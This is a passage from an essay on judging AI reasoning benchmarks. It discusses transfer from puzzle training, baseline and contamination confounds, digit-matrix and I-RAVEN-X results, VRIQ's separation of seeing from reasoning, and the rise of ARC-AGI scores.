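Training on one type of puzzle improved scores only on that type, and jigsaw training lowered the rotation score by 19 points. The model trained on all three types (last row) scored 12 points higher on rotation than the model trained only on rotation, even though it saw only 10,000 rotation puzzles and the other model saw about 83,000. Unless this was luck in a single training run, the other puzzles helped with rotation when the training data also included rotation puzzles.

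*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains across tasks. Its library generates more than 100 kinds of text problem, from algebra to Sudoku, including tasks in the style of ARC but apparently no Raven-style matrices. The researchers trained a model with three billion weights on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers or reading a table in a spiral, raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points.

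On ARC, the category most similar to Raven's test, however, the model's score fell from 6.5% to 4.2% after training on algebra and to 4.3% after training on games. All three scores are so low that the drops mean little, but they give no sign that the training improved abstraction from examples.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (May 2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues reported transfer from puzzles to difficult mathematics. The extra training used four logic puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid or connects islands to satisfy a set of constraints, and included no mathematics problems. The test was 100 hard competition problems, each counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

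The model solved 16 of the 100 problems at the start, 23 after learning to imitate a stronger model's written solutions to the puzzles, and 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 36 when the reinforcement learning instead gave a bonus for correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write. With so few problems, chance could explain any one of these steps, but probably not the whole rise from 16 to 36.

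The researchers also examined how the model's written reasoning changed during training. At first, the model solved the mathematics problems in about three distinct steps each and almost never tried out a hypothesis or backtracked. After the imitation stage, its solutions had about 20 steps, including four checks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of the runs of calculating and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of both. So the model seems to have carried over ways of working, such as checking a result and trying something else when it fails. These are useful in many subjects, but they are not the same as recognising a relation in one setting and finding it again in another.

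### How a transfer gain can mislead

A network may improve on a new task because the pictures are familiar rather than the relations. Some of the odd-one-out puzzles use much the same shapes as the matrices, so SCL may have done better on them partly because it could already tell a triangle from a square. A useful control would be a third network trained first only to name the shapes in the same panels. If it gained as much on the odd-one-out puzzles as the network that solved matrices, then learning to reason about the matrices would have contributed nothing to the gain.

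When a language model's score rises after training, part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Training in *Reasoning Gym* includes a small reward for putting the answer in the required form, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the early jump in reward partly to this. Their tables count only correct answers, but the scoring program may fail to recognise a correct answer in the wrong form. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry may be too low for this reason, since the same model could already solve 48.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A model trained only to use the answer format would be a better baseline than the original model.

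Baseline scores also depend on the prompt. Jeddi and colleagues report that jigsaw training improved a model's general image understanding but not its performance on other puzzles. When the prompt told the models to reason in writing first, the original model averaged 72.9% on six standard tests and the jigsaw-trained model averaged 75.7%. Without that instruction, the averages were 74.9% and 75.2%. The instruction had lowered the original model's average by 2 points, so most of the 2.8-point gain after training came from reversing that drop.

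The same team retested a released *VisualSphinx* model. Feng and colleagues had found that training on their puzzles raised its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 60.0% to 65.3%. In the retest, it scored 66.3% before the puzzle training and 67.8% after. The change in test procedure raised the baseline by 6.3 points, more than the training raised the score in either test.

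A model may also have had the skill before the training being tested. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same generated mathematics tasks, one gained 9.7 points on MATH and the other 1.1. Much of that gap must come from how the models differed beforehand. Maniparambil and colleagues say that their model's mathematical knowledge came from earlier training, and that puzzles could only improve how it searched for and checked solutions.

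They count 32 attempts because they want to separate new abilities from old ones that have become more reliable. This helps, but only up to a point. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

If training raises the 1% to 5%, the figure becomes 81%. The problem would then probably count as newly solved, even though the model could already solve it occasionally.

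A lower score on a new task may show that training damaged other abilities, rather than that the puzzle skill was useless elsewhere. Feng and colleagues also trained the larger model to imitate written solutions to their puzzles, instead of using reinforcement learning. In the better of two versions, its puzzle score rose to 49.5%, but its score on one mathematics test fell from 61.2% to 44.5%. With reinforcement learning, that mathematics score rose slightly, to 62.3%. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different amounts of computation.

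### Transfer in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with it except perhaps an underlying ability. People readily show near transfer but seldom far transfer. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that several weeks of practice on a demanding memory task raised scores on matrix puzzles, but their comparison group had no training. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the later studies and found no convincing far transfer in those where the comparison group practised something else, so here too much of the apparent gain depended on a weak baseline.

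Practice on intelligence tests has similarly narrow effects, as Sommer and Arendasy concluded. Kvashchev's programme of creative problem-solving seems to have had broader effects, but it was varied and lasted three years. Networks show roughly the same pattern, with clear gains on similar puzzles and inconsistent gains on less similar ones. It would be unfair to expect a network to gain more from matrix puzzles than people do.

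Limited transfer means different things for people and networks. A person who practices matrices for a month and gets no better at other tasks may still reason well about many things, because they already had that ability and used it on the puzzles. A network that started with random weights and trained only on matrices could only have gained a general ability from that training. If the training doesn't help it with any other task, there is little reason to think it has one.

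## Judging the scores of general-purpose AI models

Companies train general-purpose models on a large part of the public internet. A researcher can then give one of these models a Raven-style puzzle, much as a psychologist would give one to a person. This answers part of Mitchell's objection, because nobody has first trained the model on a million puzzles from the test's own generator.

A general-purpose model may have been trained on the test, its rules or similar puzzles. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell.

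### What a model may have practised on

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) point out in *I-RAVEN-X* that I-RAVEN's test puzzles and their solutions are available online. A model that had memorised them could score well without reasoning. A general-purpose model has probably also read about the rules, since the 1990 catalogue appears in many papers on the subject, though this is more like coaching than memorising the answers. A company may also have trained its model on similar puzzles, as several teams have done openly with reinforcement learning.

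Comparing published puzzles with new ones of the same difficulty gives a rough estimate of memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the published puzzles and solves the rest as often as it solves new ones:

score on published puzzles = *m* + (1 − *m*) × score on new puzzles

A model that scores 90% on the published puzzles and 80% on the new ones could have memorised half of the published set (*m* = 0.5), even though the gap is only ten points. This comparison requires new puzzles that are exactly as hard as the old ones, and these are difficult to make.

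Practice on similar puzzles also has a large effect on these models' scores. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on picture puzzles that they classed as measures of fluid intelligence. People scored 82.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 29.3%. Their own model, with only about eight billion weights, scored 63.8% after training on puzzles from the same collection. Three other small models scored 51% to 57% after fine-tuning. Training is a more likely reason that these small models beat GPT-5.2 than greater fluid intelligence. When companies don't disclose their training data, practice on similar puzzles could also explain a gap between two commercial models.

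### The debate over digit matrices

An early case for general reasoning came from Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu in 2023. (Webb also worked on the Slot Abstractor.) They wanted to test GPT-3, which could not accept pictures, so they rewrote Raven's puzzles with digits. Here is a simple example of the format:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | ? |

The rule is a distribution of three values, so the answer is 9. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) explains that this translation preserves the relations in the original puzzle and puts them in a form a language model can read. GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the problems, whether it chose the answer from a list or had to produce it. Webb and his co-authors had invented the format, so they argued that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They concluded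 that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from general training on text.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell challenged this in 2024 by changing features of the problems that should make no difference. In one version of the digit matrices, they moved the gap away from the bottom-right corner, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols. Moving the gap lowered the GPT models' scores much more than people's, but replacing the digits did not. This may be because language models are trained to continue text, and a matrix with its gap at the end can be solved that way, whereas a gap in the middle requires the model to use text on both sides of it.

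They found a sharper contrast with letter strings, another kind of puzzle in the 2023 study. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. But if the puzzle supplies a new alphabet with *e* and *m* swapped, *a b c d* becomes *a b c m*, so *i j k l* should become *i j k e*. People did well on simple problems of this kind, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Beger and colleagues cite this work and a similar study by Damian Hodel and Jevin West as evidence that the models' success was not robust.

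Webb and his co-authors replied that the new alphabets also test counting. To find the letter after *l* in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models of that period did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems. A model may therefore fail an altered task for reasons other than an inability to reason by analogy. But the code handled part of the task, so GPT-4's success doesn't establish that the model could apply the relation unaided.

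This exchange is dated because it concerned GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the method is still useful. Beger and colleagues found that replacing the digits in ARC tasks with arbitrary symbols lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 14 points.

### I-RAVEN-X: longer rows and larger numbers

Camposampiero and colleagues made a harder text version of I-RAVEN with a new generator, so a model could not recall the published answers. They lengthened each row from three panels to ten and widened the range of each attribute from 10 values to as many as 1,000. The kinds of rules are the same, but an arithmetic rule now involves more and larger numbers.

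The table below compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. "Arithmetic" is the model's accuracy on attributes governed by an arithmetic rule. The I-RAVEN-X columns use the range of 1,000 values.

| Model | I-RAVEN, overall | I-RAVEN-X, overall | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 45.0% | 0.4% |
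| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |

The overall scores hide most of what happened. Llama-3 got almost no arithmetic right on I-RAVEN-X and still chose the correct answer in about three quarters of the puzzles. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. In RAVEN, two of the three attributes of a single figure can follow an arithmetic rule. Suppose that each of the four kinds of rule is equally likely. Then 9/16 of the puzzles have no arithmetic rule, 6/16 have one and 1/16 have two. A solver who is perfect on everything else will have two candidates left when one attribute is missing and four when two are missing. Its expected score is

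(9/16 × 1) + (6/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/4) ≈ 0.77

GPT-4 scored 76.6%. If I-RAVEN-X follows the same pattern, a model with no grasp of its arithmetic rules could get that score.

GPT-4 also needed a good deal of help to score 93.2% on I-RAVEN. The researchers queried it 21 times per puzzle, asking about each attribute separately and combining repeated answers. It scored 74.8% when they put all the attributes in one prompt and queried it seven times. Separating the attributes is part of solving a matrix, so the prompt writers deserve some of the credit for the higher score. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 needed only one query per puzzle and didn't need the attributes separated for them.

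Scores could drop from I-RAVEN to I-RAVEN-X because the models have trouble with longer sums or because they had memorised some of the older puzzles. The first explanation fits better, since GPT-4's losses were greatest on arithmetic rules and DeepSeek R1's overall score did not fall at all.

The researchers then added noise to imitate imperfect vision. They included up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values, and they replaced each definite value with several possible values, giving the correct one a probability as low as 51%. At medium effort, o3-mini scored 81.0% without noise, 69.8% with ten irrelevant attributes and 75.6% with the uncertain values. With both, o3-mini scored 17.0%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 82.8% to about 23%.

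The cause of the collapse is unclear. On the noisiest puzzles, o3-mini's arithmetic score was 41.1%, only a little below its 45.6% with the irrelevant attributes alone, so arithmetic can't account for it. The researchers suggest that the prompts may have become too complex, or that the models cannot keep track of several uncertain values at once. Raven's test normally includes irrelevant detail, but it never requires a person to work out the size of a square from a list of probabilities. The combined result is therefore better evidence about reasoning under uncertainty than about abstraction.

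### Text matrices and picture matrices

Text versions also let a model attempt the puzzle without having to interpret an image. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on 140 picture puzzles from RAVEN and 200 text matrices generated for the study, with a string of characters in each cell. For example, the strings might get longer by two characters at each step, or every string in a row might have an even number of vowels.

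The picture scores below are averages of the published results for RAVEN's seven arrangements.

| Solver | Text, choosing an answer | Text, writing an answer | Pictures, choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | 10.0% |
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% | 81.4% |

These models appear to reason better than people if judged only by the text results, but worse if judged only by the picture results. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that the models' trouble with pictures is "a property of the model rather than the task itself". This inference is too strong, because the text and picture puzzles have different rules. Counting vowels is also tedious for people, and the human scores on the text puzzles come from only nine participants, who rated the effort at 6.5 out of 7. ConceptARC gives a better comparison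 because it presents the same tasks in both forms, and o3 still did far worse on it with images than with text.

The picture puzzles came from the original RAVEN, where the correct answer can be found from the eight candidates alone by taking the most common value of each attribute. A model that identified the attributes accurately and used this method would have scored nearly 100%. The best of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49.3%. So the flaw does not seem to have inflated the scores much, perhaps because the models could not identify the attributes well enough to exploit it.

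The same study offers a little of the evidence psychologists use to interpret a person's score. Across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 75% of the variation, similar to *g* in people. In people, Raven's is among the tests that correlate most strongly with other mental tests. But among the models that took the picture matrices, scores were almost unrelated to average performance on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09.

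Picture scores did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC, but only six models had results for both. Much of that correlation comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on both tests. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65. These samples are tiny, but they don't support treating a model's score on picture matrices as a sign of general ability.

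### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Newer models do much better with pictures. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles of five kinds, including matrices. Each kind has one version made of abstract shapes and another made of realistic images. These are the results for matrices.

| Solver | Abstract matrices | Realistic-image matrices |
|---|---|---|
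| GPT-5.2 | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% |

The researchers report that every model scored below humans, which is true of the averages over all five kinds of puzzle. On abstract matrices, though, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score is only about three points below the human score, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance with 141 puzzles and 60 human answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the best current score is probably higher.

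Contamination seems unlikely to explain these results entirely. The researchers took some of the abstract puzzles from public examination papers and changed their appearance, but the realistic puzzles were new. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on the realistic puzzles. People also found these easier, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the abstract ones.

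To separate seeing from reasoning, the researchers chose 209 realistic puzzles that words could describe fully without revealing the rule. The model had to describe the puzzle, then solve it. A second model compared each description with one that people had checked, and it agreed with human judges 92.8% of the time. The last column below comes from rearranging

overall accuracy = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *w*

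where *d* is the share of descriptions judged correct, *r* is the accuracy on those puzzles and *w* is the accuracy on the others.

| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Accuracy with a correct description | Accuracy with a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
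| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

For the first three models, a faulty description usually went with a wrong answer, although GPT-4o had only 16 faulty descriptions. The small models evidently failed many puzzles because they could not see them properly. Giving them a correct description raised their matrix scores by 10 to 15 points.

For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of the description made no difference to the answer. Their descriptions may have left out details the models used, or the judge may have faulted the descriptions over details that did not matter. Claude Opus 5 described the picture correctly in 16 of its 19 errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 21 of its 25. These errors look like failures of reasoning, though a model can describe a picture correctly and still misjudge something when it compares the panels.

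The result may not extend to abstract matrices. The researchers picked these 209 puzzles because they were easy to put into words, which favours puzzles that are easy to see. Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points lower on abstract matrices than on realistic ones, even though the two sets test the same kind of reasoning. Poor vision for shapes and patterns probably explains part of that gap, so a low score on abstract pictures is still weak evidence that a model cannot find the rule.

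### What happened to ARC

Chollet designed ARC to limit how much practice could raise a score. Each of the 1,000 handmade tasks has its own rule, and he published only 800 of the tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, calls the original version ARC-AGI-1 and has added two successors.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 21% |
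| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1 | about 54% |
| Late 2024 | Preview of o3, low and high effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 88% |
| 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of grid operations that its author had written by hand. The best entry in 2024 used a language model and trained it further during the test. For each new task, such a program makes extra examples from the demonstrations, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and adjusts the model's weights on them before answering. This practice uses only what the task supplies, so it is more like studying the demonstrations than studying leaked answers.

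OpenAI's o3 preview then scored above the 64% that people average on ARC's public evaluation tasks, as Beger and colleagues note. OpenAI had included ARC's public training tasks in the model's training, so the format was not new to it. The model had not been trained on the 100 tasks used to score it.

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks can be solved without broad prior knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations from the public training and evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore deserves less credit than it once seemed to, though the same approach solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

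ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for the models of its time. Haznitrama and colleagues list scores of 9.9% for GPT-5 and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. By December 2026, the test barely distinguished the best systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the test's private tasks.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program to transform the grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one. The score reflects the whole system, including the procedure its developer built around the model.

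ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% under the same set-ups, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

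The gap between the two set-ups is as large as many gaps between models. Under the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so it may have to work out the same things again. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting retained the model's reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit. If the aim is to test whether a model can learn a game's rules, discarding its reasoning adds a largely unrelated difficulty. The standard set-up does have the advantage of treating every company's model alike.

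### What hidden and changing tests protect against

A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. Vakde observes that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks also occurs in its training tasks. To the extent that this is also true of the hidden tasks, they resemble PGM's ordinary split, where new puzzles are made from familiar components. Developers have also generated large numbers of artificial ARC tasks. So the rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that systems can now solve new puzzles of this kind, but not how much they depend on practice with similar ones.

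Some test sets are also more secret than others. ARC Prize calls one of its sets "semi-private" because testing a commercial model on it requires sending the tasks to the company's servers. Competition entries run offline on a separate private set, so their scores are less likely to reflect leaked tasks.

Even without a leak, many attempts at a small test can inflate the best score. Suppose 100 equally good programs each have a 54% chance of solving any task in a set of 100. By luck alone, the best score would typically be about 66%. According to Faisal, the 2026 competitions drew 98,208 entries. Ranking the finalists on tasks not used in the earlier scoring removes much of this inflation.

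Replacing the test makes old practice less useful. The first scores on a new version are especially informative because developers haven't had time to prepare their models for it. But test writers usually choose tasks that people can solve and current models fail. Low first scores partly result from that choice, and they don't show that earlier successes were meaningless. A new version may also test something different, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its games. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will require models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

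Raven-style puzzles for general-purpose models have had less of this protection, although Mitchell recommended it in 2021. The realistic puzzles in *VRIQ* were new when the researchers tested the models, but are now public, along with their answers. The researchers discourage developers from training on the puzzles but cannot enforce this, so the scores of later models will be harder to interpret.
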